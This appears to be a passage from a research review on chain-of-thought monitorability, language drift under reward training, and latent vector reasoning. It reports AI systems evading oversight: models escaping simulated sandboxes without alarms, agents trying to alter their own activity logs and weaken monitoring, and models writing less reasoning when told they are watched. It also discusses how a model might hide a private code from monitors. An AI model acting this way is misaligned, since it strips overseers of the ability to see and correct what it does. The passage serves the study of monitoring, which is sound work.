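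If the reference model would write "punk" with probability 0.001 and the model in training does so with probability 0.4, the ratio is 400, and its natural logarithm is about 6. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty for writing "punk" once is therefore 0.6, which is hardly ever worth incurring if a correct answer earns a reward of 1. When $\beta$ is 0.001, the penalty is 0.006, too small to discourage the model much.

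The effect of the reference model also depends on its input. Lee's bonus for plausible English came from a language model that was given only the message, so the message could be good English about the wrong thing. In Lee's example, "democracy is a political system" would satisfy this bonus even if the intended message was about two elephants and a lion. The KL penalty above is stricter because its reference model is also given the prompt. Given the French word for child, it assigns a high probability to "child".

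Lu and colleagues found that a KL penalty can even backfire. In their translation game, it led to worse English and worse German than using no remedy at all. They trace this to one part of the formula. If $P$ is the model in training and $Q$ the reference, then

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = -H(P) - \mathbb{E}_P[\log Q],$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. Making the divergence small therefore also rewards randomness, which made the drift worse. When they kept only the second term, the results improved on both scores, though the English still drifted more than with their own method. Their reference model was a general model of image captions, not a copy of the translator, so the result may not carry over to the usual setup.

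Another remedy is to keep imitating human text during reward training, as the negotiators did in every fifth update. Lu's group tried this with three different weights on the imitation. The last row shows their own method, which uses new learners.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Reward alone | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| Reward plus imitation, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
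| Reward plus imitation, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Reward plus imitation, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| New learners | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Imitation with a weight of 1 kept the English intact without making the German worse, but a weight of 5 hindered the network.

Grounding ties words to something outside the conversation. Lee and colleagues used a separate model that matches captions to photos, and added to the reward the log-probability of the right photo given the English message. A message that uses "punk" for a small child should match the photo poorly, and the researchers saw no such swaps in networks trained with both bonuses. Grounding alone raised English BLEU only from 12.4 to 14.2, because a message can match a photo without being grammatical. It's also less clear what to ground a chain of thought in, since a program can check a line of arithmetic but not a sentence like "the user probably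 wants the shorter version."

Lazaridou and colleagues took the more drastic step of preventing the reward from changing the language model. In their game, a speaker had to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. A frozen captioning model proposed 20 captions, and the reward trained only a separate part that chose among them. This speaker communicated with people better than the alternatives tested. The choice of caption mattered on hard pairs of images, where a person found the target 81% of the time when given a random human caption of it, and 97% of the time when the speaker had picked a caption that told the two scenes apart.

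Freezing the language model keeps the grammar intact, but the speaker's choice of caption can still carry a private meaning. A choice among 20 captions conveys up to 4.3 bits, and a speaker and listener trained together could use those bits to encode information unrelated to the captions' ordinary meaning.

The remaining remedy uses new learners, which made invented codes more orderly in Li and Bowling's experiments. In Lu's version, called seeded iterated learning, the goal is to preserve a language that already has order. Each round of the translation game goes like this:

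1. The researchers copy the current pair of networks, the student, to make a teacher.
2. The teacher trains on the reward for 4,000 steps, and its English starts to drift.
3. The teacher translates a set of French captions into English.
4. The student's first network imitates these translations, but for only 200 steps.
5. The student's second network gets 300 steps to adjust to the new English, and the next round begins.

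The student is trained too briefly to copy everything, so it learns the teacher's regular patterns and misses many of the irregular ones. After most rounds, a separate language model scored the student's English as more natural than the teacher's. This method gave the best German in the table without making the English worse. When the researchers switched to ordinary reward training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English got worse quickly each time, so it had been stable only because the relearning continued.

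The network still had trouble with rare words, and wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man in a harness climbing a rock wall. A later paper from the same group, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that imitation can collapse late in training and that seeded iterated learning makes a network worse at predicting human text. It combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

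In both translation studies, the best German came from networks whose English stayed fairly readable, so the English could stay readable without hurting performance. Lee's bonuses added information from captions and photos, which could explain their gains. Seeded iterated learning uses no extra data, so it is better evidence that the task didn't require the drifted language. However, both studies used small networks to translate captions, and a model that reasons for thousands of tokens might gain more from changing its language.

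### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reasoning models go through much the same two stages, learning from human text and then from rewards for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a nearly pure case. The company DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. After 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of the model, called R1-Zero, on a set of competition maths problems had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

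The model's reasoning became hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. This mixing is a mild form of drift. If the Chinese words keep their usual meanings, a reader who knows both languages can still follow the reasoning, and so can most language models used as monitors.

DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.001. Every 400 steps, it also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so the penalty limited how fast the language could change but not how far. In the example above, the probability of "punk" rose from 0.001 to 0.4. If it rose by the same factor in each of ten stages, with a new reference model after each, the logarithm of the probability ratio would be about 0.6 at each stage instead of 6.

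For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the fraction of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target is English and 170 of 200 words are English, the model earns 0.85. DeepSeek found that this reward made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but kept it because people prefer text they can read.

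That small drop in performance could mean that mixing languages helps a little, perhaps because some ideas are shorter or more familiar in Chinese, or that any second goal interferes somewhat with the first. The reward only checks which language each word belongs to, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is readable. The model with the shuffled vocabulary, which wrote "violin under Tuesday moss the" for a multiplication, would earn a perfect 1.

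### Illegible reasoning in later models

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning legible if a person can follow it, and treats whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer as a separate question. Legibility has proved difficult to measure. Jose (2025) reported that R1 often wrote gibberish while solving hard science questions. GPT-4o, another language model, gave the reasoning an average illegibility score of 4.3, and many samples scored 7 or above.

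In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same 100 questions and changed only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score fell to 2.3, and no sample scored above 5. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Most of the gibberish probably came from the original host setting up the model incorrectly, not from R1's training. Jose replied that this was convincing and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

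The grading also has problems. Jose had heard from others that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some text that was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar limits of using a language model as the judge and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

The odd language in OpenAI's models is better established. In one sample that OpenAI published, an experimental model's reasoning about whether to use code against instructions includes the phrase "is parted of conversation—they may monitor" and refers to the model as "Myself". A reader can work out that "parted" means "part" here, but other passages are much harder to understand. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects examples from o3, including "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions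 illusions marinade". On science puzzles, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as the word appears in ordinary human text.

The problem can come back in another form in newer models. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released in early 2026, the model wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, much like the mixed languages of R1-Zero. They became more common when the reasoning got stuck in loops.

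### What the odd words might be doing

The simplest reason for a model to change its language would be compression. People's private notes are hard for others to read because they leave out whatever the writer doesn't need. In the LessWrong discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, someone who had seen OpenAI reasoning from before safety training likens it to such notes, "less 'new alien language'" than personal shorthand. Phrases like "is parted of conversation" fit this description, but the repetitions don't. Someone in the same discussion asks why a model would write one word several times in a row if the purpose were to save space.

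The odd words could also be leftovers that do nothing. 1a3orn compares them to an athlete's lucky socks. An athlete who wins in red socks may keep wearing them, and reward training is even worse at working out what caused a success. The rule in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how this can happen. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

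Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's score is positive and less likely if it's negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose also that three of the answers happen to contain the stumble "illusions illusions", and that two of these are correct. Their scores add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.9, so training makes the stumble more likely, although it didn't help make the answers correct.

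Over many questions, such accidents should mostly cancel out, unless the stumble tends to accompany something useful, such as a long and persistent attempt at a hard problem. Meta seems to have seen this while training a coding model called CWM. In a passage quoted under 1a3orn's essay, the company reports that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer at first, but can increase later, after some attempts succeed despite containing it.

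The last possibility is a private code, in which the odd words carry information that the model uses but a reader can't recover. This would be the worst case for monitoring, and it is plausible, because researchers have shown that models can be trained to encode their reasoning. 1a3orn doubts that ordinary reward training leads to such a code, because English already has words for fine shades of meaning, such as the difference between a "robust" plan and a "reasonable" one. A model that learned these distinctions from people would gain little from developing a second system, especially if reward training mostly strengthens skills the model already has.

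If a model used a code to hide things from people, it should use the code more when people are likely to be checking. But o3 used "marinade" less on puzzles about AI alignment, where a model might expect scrutiny, than on the science puzzles. On the alignment puzzles, the word was 6,943 times as common as in human text. This is evidence against deliberate hiding, at least with that word, but it isn't evidence for or against a code that developed only because it was useful.

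To tell the explanations apart, researchers can extend the paraphrasing test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest. Besides having another model put the odd words into plain English, researchers could delete the words or replace them with the same number of meaningless tokens, and check after each change whether the answers get worse. The meaningless tokens would test whether the odd words help just by giving the model room to compute, which the filler-token experiments showed that text without content can do. 1a3orn adds that nonsense might help a model get unstuck, as a walk does for a person.

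| If the odd words are | Deleting them | Paraphrasing them | Replacing them with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorthand | Hurts | Changes little | Hurts |
| Leftovers | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little |
| A private code | Hurts | Hurts | Hurts |
| Room to compute, or a break | Hurts somewhat | Changes little if the length stays the same | Changes little |

1a3orn makes similar predictions for deletion, and the other columns follow from the explanations themselves. A good paraphrase should hurt performance only if the passage is a private code. But the paraphrasing model may be unable to paraphrase a passage like "vantage illusions parted", and then only the other two edits help. Since unfamiliar text can hurt performance by itself, researchers also need to edit ordinary passages of the same length, and should count the odd passages as useful only if editing them does more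 damage.

So far these are mostly predictions. Jose expected that deleting the odd words would make models slightly worse, because a model can come to rely on habits that began as accidents. Jose's data, which included 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, showed hardly any overall link between legibility and correct answers, but the faulty hosting may have affected those results too.

In the rerun, R1 did better when its reasoning was legible. This doesn't show whether the gibberish helped compared with writing nothing, since the fault that produced it probably harmed the rest of the reasoning too. Jose points out that illegible text might be less useful than clear text but still help a model do something a monitor can't follow. To test that, researchers would have to edit the reasoning of a correctly hosted model that still writes illegibly, such as o3, but OpenAI has released only samples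 of o3's raw reasoning.

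## How well written reasoning can be monitored today

Even perfectly legible reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. To measure how often a monitor catches what matters, researchers create situations where they already know what the model did, let the monitor judge, and count its mistakes. Many recent studies build on a set of tests by Guan and colleagues, described in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The set has 13 evaluations with 24 environments in total. The evaluations fall into three groups, one for each of the properties the paper distinguishes: influence, process and outcome.

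| Kind of test | What the researchers know | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and its behavior changed | Whether the hint explains the answer |
| Process | Experts have listed the few ways to solve the problem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | They can check the result, for example whether a program cheats its tests | Whether the model cheated |

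Some of the tests concern misbehavior such as cheating or flattery. Others use ordinary maths, physics and health questions, which still work if a model cheats too rarely to provide examples.

### Turning verdicts into a score

The usual score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags runs that have the property. The true negative rate (TNR) is how often it does not flag runs that lack the property. Some studies report the g-mean, which is the square root of TPR × TNR.

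Suppose a model does 1,000 coding tasks and cheats on 50. A monitor flags 40 of those 50 runs, and also 95 of the 950 honest ones. Its TPR is 40/50 = 0.8 and its TNR is 855/950 = 0.9, so its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 950 of the 1,000 runs correctly but score 0. A monitor that flagged every run would also score 0, and one that flagged half the runs at random would score about 0.25.

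A monitor can get a good score even when most of its alarms are false. The monitor in this example raised 135 alarms, of which 40, or 30%, flagged actual cheating. If cheating were a tenth as common, the score would stay the same, but only about 4% of the alarms would be real.

Intervention tests are harder to score, because nobody can see whether an intervention, such as a hint, caused a particular answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by an intervention if it happens with the intervention and would not have happened without it. A single run shows only one of these cases, so researchers have to compare how often the outcome happens with and without the intervention over many runs.

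Say a model solves a problem in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 runs with it. At least 60 of the 80 successes must be due to the hint, which is a share of 0.75. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calls this share $R_{\text{effect}}$ and uses it to adjust the monitor's result:

$$\text{Score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of successes that the monitor attributes to the hint}}{R_{\text{effect}}},\ 1\right)$$

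If the monitor attributes 48 of the 80 successes to the hint, its score is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. A monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get a perfect 1 under this formula, a weakness that g-mean² avoids.

Both approaches leave out some cases an overseer might care about. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that the causal definition excludes any influence on the reasoning that doesn't change the outcome. If a model reads a leaked answer but would have solved the problem anyway, the leak doesn't count.

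### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

In almost every setting that OpenAI tested, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The comparison included OpenAI's own models and three from other developers that show their full reasoning. Most of these models were fairly monitorable. The main exception was on Scruples, a test for reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low.

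When monitors watched o4-mini, extra thinking improved their predictions more if they could read its chain of thought than if they saw only its actions and answer. This matters for plans to have a weaker, trusted model watch a stronger one, because the weaker model could make up for some of its disadvantage by thinking longer.

Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, so the researchers tried to get more reasoning from a model after it had answered. They kept its original reasoning and answer in context and asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Monitors then made better predictions, especially about models that had first reasoned only briefly. Their predictions improved less when they saw only the model's replies to these questions, so the new reasoning contained information that the replies left out.

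To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. A small model that reasoned for longer could come close to the capability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slightly lower capability that come with using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen in hidden states without being written down. The evidence for the size of the tax is limited, since OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend.

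OpenAI found no clear sign that reinforcement learning reduced monitorability in two of its large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs can't show what happens at much larger scales.

### When reward training helps, and when it doesn't

Other work also found the early rise, and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined its source in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The reward depended only on accuracy and format. They trained separate copies for 800 steps on maths, code, science, instruction following (tasks with explicit constraints, such as a word limit) or mixtures of these. Then they planted hints in test questions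 and measured g-mean², with a 32-billion-parameter model as the monitor.

The next table averages both models' scores over science, code and general questions. The early gain is the improvement from the starting score to the best score in the first 300 steps, and the late gain is any further improvement on that score.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
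| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Picking the best of several noisy scores probably inflated the early gains somewhat. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative. Training on science made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to monitor even on science questions, and much harder on code. The best results came from training on everything except instruction following for 600 steps, then on instruction following alone for another 600. With this recipe, Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 0.639, compared with 0.542 without the second stage. The smaller model's score peaked at 0.566, compared with 0.420. A monitor that catches 80% of the cases and clears 80% of the others would score 0.64.

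During training, monitorability and task performance moved together in some domains and in opposite directions in others. Letting models write longer reasoning during training improved their performance but could reduce the gain in monitorability. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning helps monitors, because OpenAI compared the same models at different reasoning efforts.

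The rise in monitorability coincided with less varied answers and more attention to the prompt. It didn't coincide with answers depending more on the reasoning, and attention from the answer back to the reasoning often fell. A model that attends more to its prompt may just mention the planted hint more often. That would help a monitor looking for hints, but not necessarily one looking for a plan the model came up with itself.

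Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability on harder test questions. This is compatible with the necessity argument, which predicts that hard problems force reasoning into the text. Copying a hinted answer takes hardly any reasoning, however hard the question is, so we can learn little from a hint test about tasks where the misbehavior itself is difficult.

### What a model can work out without writing

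The more recent evidence is less encouraging. Pachocki and colleagues studied two properties that could make monitoring harder. No-CoT capability is how hard a task a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning contains. They found that no-CoT capability improves with better pretraining and some architecture changes, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability.

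Researchers can express no-CoT capability as the time a person would need for the hardest problems a model solves without written working. Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with maths problems in their report of December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not measurements of how long the model took.

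Pretraining quality is usually measured by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose four tokens of text end with "23", the answer to 7 + 8 × 2, and the author left out the working. A model gives the first three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.625, and gives "23" a probability of 0.25. The product is 0.0625 and its fourth root is 0.5, so the perplexity is 2, the same as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If a better model does the sum internally and gives "23" a probability of 0.9, the perplexity falls to about 1.45.

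This example suggests why lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning. People skip steps when they write. A textbook may give a result without the algebra, and a programmer may write the right line of code without explaining how they found it. To predict such text well, a model has to work out the missing steps before it produces the next token, and pretraining doesn't reward it for writing them down. This skill can carry over to tasks where an overseer would want to see the steps.

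In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that the perplexity of a base model (one before any reward training) is strongly correlated with the finished model's capability without a chain of thought. The author asks every leading developer to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done. The correlation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from better prediction itself, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger. Lower perplexity also doesn't explain all of the jump to 40 minutes. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which would give it more opaque serial depth than an ordinary model with the same layers.

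OpenAI's perplexity figures may also help explain why the outlook for monitoring seemed better a year ago. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Perplexity then improved from GPT-5.3 onward, and had improved hugely by GPT-6.2. The models in OpenAI's 2025 tests, such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, all date from the period when perplexity barely changed. They improved mainly by reasoning more in writing, which gave monitors more to read. Once pretraining started to improve again, models could also do more without writing out their reasoning.

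This explanation depends on figures that are hard to compare. OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a word is one token with a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4. If another tokenizer splits the same word into two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the perplexity is 2, even though both models give the word the same probability.

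No-CoT capability is a limited proxy for monitorability because it measures how much reasoning a model could leave unwritten rather than how much it actually leaves unwritten. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may still tend to write it out. Performance on competition maths may also be a poor guide to how much unwritten planning a model could do for a task such as copying itself to another server. The 40-minute figure does show that the necessity argument now covers fewer tasks than it did.

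A low figure wouldn't be enough for safety either. A model may need to write out most of its reasoning but still use one important factor without mentioning it, as in the thyroid diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied.

### How much control models have over their reasoning

Even a model that has to reason in writing might evade a monitor if it could choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this kind of control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a keyword the problem calls for. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction, and it ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models.

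The models AISI tested recently were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, according to 凤凰网, but they still struggled to do this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested models only with explicit instructions to leave something out, and has no figures on how often they do so in normal use.

The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability is unclear. In the March study, a small open model's controllability fell to less than a tenth of its starting value during reinforcement learning on maths, but Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. The type of task might explain the difference. A model rewarded for maths learns nothing about following instructions, while a model rewarded for following a user's instructions about its answers may start to apply them to its reasoning too. If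 so, instruction-following data could have opposite effects, because it could raise controllability but also gave Xiong and colleagues their largest gains in monitorability.

Controllability is a weaker proxy than no-CoT capability because, as OpenAI acknowledges, following a user's request to avoid a word isn't the same as hiding a plan for reasons of one's own. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) checked the proxy by comparing 12 models' controllability with their scores on six of Guan's evaluations. The relationship depended on the evaluation and on whether the instruction was to add something, change the style or leave something out, whereas if the proxy were reliable, the more controllable models should have been harder to monitor throughout. With only 12 models, a rank correlation has to be larger than about 0.59 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so a study of this size could easily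 miss a moderate link.

A model can also evade a monitor by writing less, which requires no fine control over its words. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when told that they were being monitored. A model that did this would once have lost much of its ability on hard tasks. That loss shrinks as no-CoT capability rises, so the two proxies are more worrying together than either is alone.

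### Monitoring in pre-release tests

AISI had expected some of these changes. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities about how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. They concluded that the conditions oversight relies on were likely to weaken unless somebody intervened. AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on whenever it tested a model before release. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

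In one of the institute's experiments, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits which resources a program can reach. The monitor checked only the models' actions and couldn't read their reasoning.

In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm. Models tested earlier did so in less than 15% of their attempts. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI hasn't revealed, did so in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught almost every attempt at escapes that required the most complicated actions.

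The 45% rate of unnoticed escapes covers only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The refusals make it harder to compare models, because a model that refuses selectively may be attempting easier cases than a model that always tries. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the result shows what the model can do, not how it would behave for customers.

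This monitor had access only to the model's actions, so its failures show how much an overseer would lose without the reasoning. They aren't evidence that chains of thought have become less informative. In 2025, monitors limited to actions were already much weaker than monitors that read the reasoning, and newer models have become better at evading action-only monitors.

Models' awareness of being tested makes all these results harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched may look safer, or easier to monitor, than it would be in use. Researchers know about these suspicions only because the models wrote them down, so a later model that doesn't mention them may still have them.

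Developers have seen similar changes in their own tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a significant drop for GPT-6 Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse without intervention. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken monitoring of the company's internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with that reasoning.

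## Continuous latent reasoning and what it gains

Developers have two reasons to let a model reason in vectors. Written reasoning is slow, and drawing a token discards the other candidates. Hao and colleagues add that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent while a few require difficult planning, yet a model uses nearly the same computation for each.

*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), a report on a new foundation model, sorts latent reasoning into continuous thought, looped computation and parallel refinement. Most of the evidence concerns the first two.

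### Teaching a model to reason in vectors

Coconut, which feeds the top hidden state back in as the next input, is hard to train because nobody knows what the right vector would be. Hao and colleagues get around this by starting with written steps and removing them in stages. For 7 + 8 × 2, the training would go like this:

1. The model learns to write "8 × 2 = 16", then "7 + 16 = 23", then the answer.
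2. Two vectors take the place of "8 × 2 = 16". The model computes them itself and learns to continue with "7 + 16 = 23" and the answer.
3. Four vectors take the place of both steps, and the model learns to give the answer straight after them.

The learning signal from the remaining text passes back through the vectors. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained GPT-2 directly on the final format, it solved 14.4% of the grade-school maths problems, less than the 16.5% it solved when trained to answer without any reasoning.

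They also ran two controls to separate the effect of the vectors from that of the staged training. One used a fixed pause token in place of each vector, and the other put nothing in place of the removed steps.

| Training | Grade-school maths | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, pause tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, no replacement | 21.6% | 95.5% |

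On the maths problems, the model scores about ten percentage points higher with the vectors than with pause tokens. On ProsQA, which tests whether a model can find a path through a web of logical relations, Coconut beats written reasoning by almost 20 points. But the model with no vectors does nearly as well, so most of that advantage comes from the staged training.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replace the stages with self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and then the answer. As the student, it computes six vectors and then gives the answer. Training makes this sum small:

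$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta L_{\text{student}} + \gamma L_{\text{KD}}$$

The first two terms measure how badly the model predicts the text in each role, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights. The third compares the teacher's and student's hidden states in every layer at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher's hidden states at that position draw on the written steps, and the student learns to reach similar states without writing the steps. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it.

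Neither method assigns a particular step to a particular vector. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this can make training unstable. When they increased the number of latent steps in Coconut to five, accuracy fell as low as 12.5%. The vectors had become nearly identical and mostly encoded numbers, with hardly any trace of the operators, such as + and −, needed to calculate with those numbers.

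SIM-CoT therefore adds a second language model during training, which has to reproduce each written step from the matching vector alone:

$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \sum_t \log p(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,t-1})$$

Here $z_k$ is the $k$-th vector and $y_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $k$-th written step. The second model isn't needed after training, so the finished system runs as fast as before. On GPT-2, training with the second model raised Coconut's accuracy on the maths problems from 36.6% to 44.8%.

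### Soft tokens and loops

Soft tokens keep more of the usual token step. The model still scores the whole vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, but its next input is an average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities:

$$z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} \, e_i$$

Token $i$ has probability $\alpha_{t,i}$ and embedding $e_i$. Suppose a model gives "16" a probability of 0.6 and "14" a probability of 0.4, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its next input is (0.6, 0.4), which contains both candidates. Soft Thinking, one of the methods compared in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026), uses such mixtures without extra training. In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) train models to use them. In one version, the model draws $K$ tokens at each step and averages their embeddings, so $K = 1$ is ordinary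 written reasoning.

A looped transformer, which runs its layers several times before each token, can still write out its reasoning. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, and the Ouro models, the larger of which has 2.6 billion, are looped language models from 2025.

| Design | What the next step receives | Scores the vocabulary | Draws a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | One token's embedding | Every step | Every step |
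| Averages of $K$ drawn tokens | Mean of $K$ embeddings | Every step | $K$ per step |
| Soft tokens | Weighted mean of all embeddings | Every step | Only for the answer |
| Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT | The top hidden state, sometimes transformed | Only for the answer | Only for the answer |
| Looped transformer | The hidden states from the last loop | After the final loop | After the final loop |

### Searching a graph with one vector

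The main theoretical argument for reasoning in vectors is that one vector can represent several options at once. For example, a model might be given a map of one-way roads (A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→G and F→H) and asked whether A leads to G or to H.

A model that writes its reasoning has to choose a road. If it starts with B, it reaches D, which is a dead end. It then has to go back and write C, E and G, for a total of five places. A model that reasons in vectors can follow both branches together:

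| Vector | Places it represents |
|---|---|
| Start | A |
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, G |

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a transformer with two layers can do this. After $c$ steps, its vector is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where $V_c$ is the set of places reachable within $c$ steps and $u_v$ is the embedding of place $v$. The first layer copies the start and end of each road to the marker that follows the road in the prompt. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every road that starts at a place it already represents, and adds the places where those roads end. A final operation removes weak noise and gives all the remaining places equal weight. To answer, the model compares the vector with both candidates. In our example, the third vector's inner product with G is $1/\sqrt{6}$,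 or about 0.41, and its inner product with H is 0.

The number of vectors needed is $D$, the diameter of the graph, which is the most steps needed to get between any two connected places. For a transformer of fixed depth that reasons in text, the best known method needs on the order of $n^2$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of places. With 100 places and a diameter of 10, that is 10 vectors against roughly 10,000 tokens. The vector method is proven to work, but the text figure is only for the best method found so far, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether text could do it in fewer steps.

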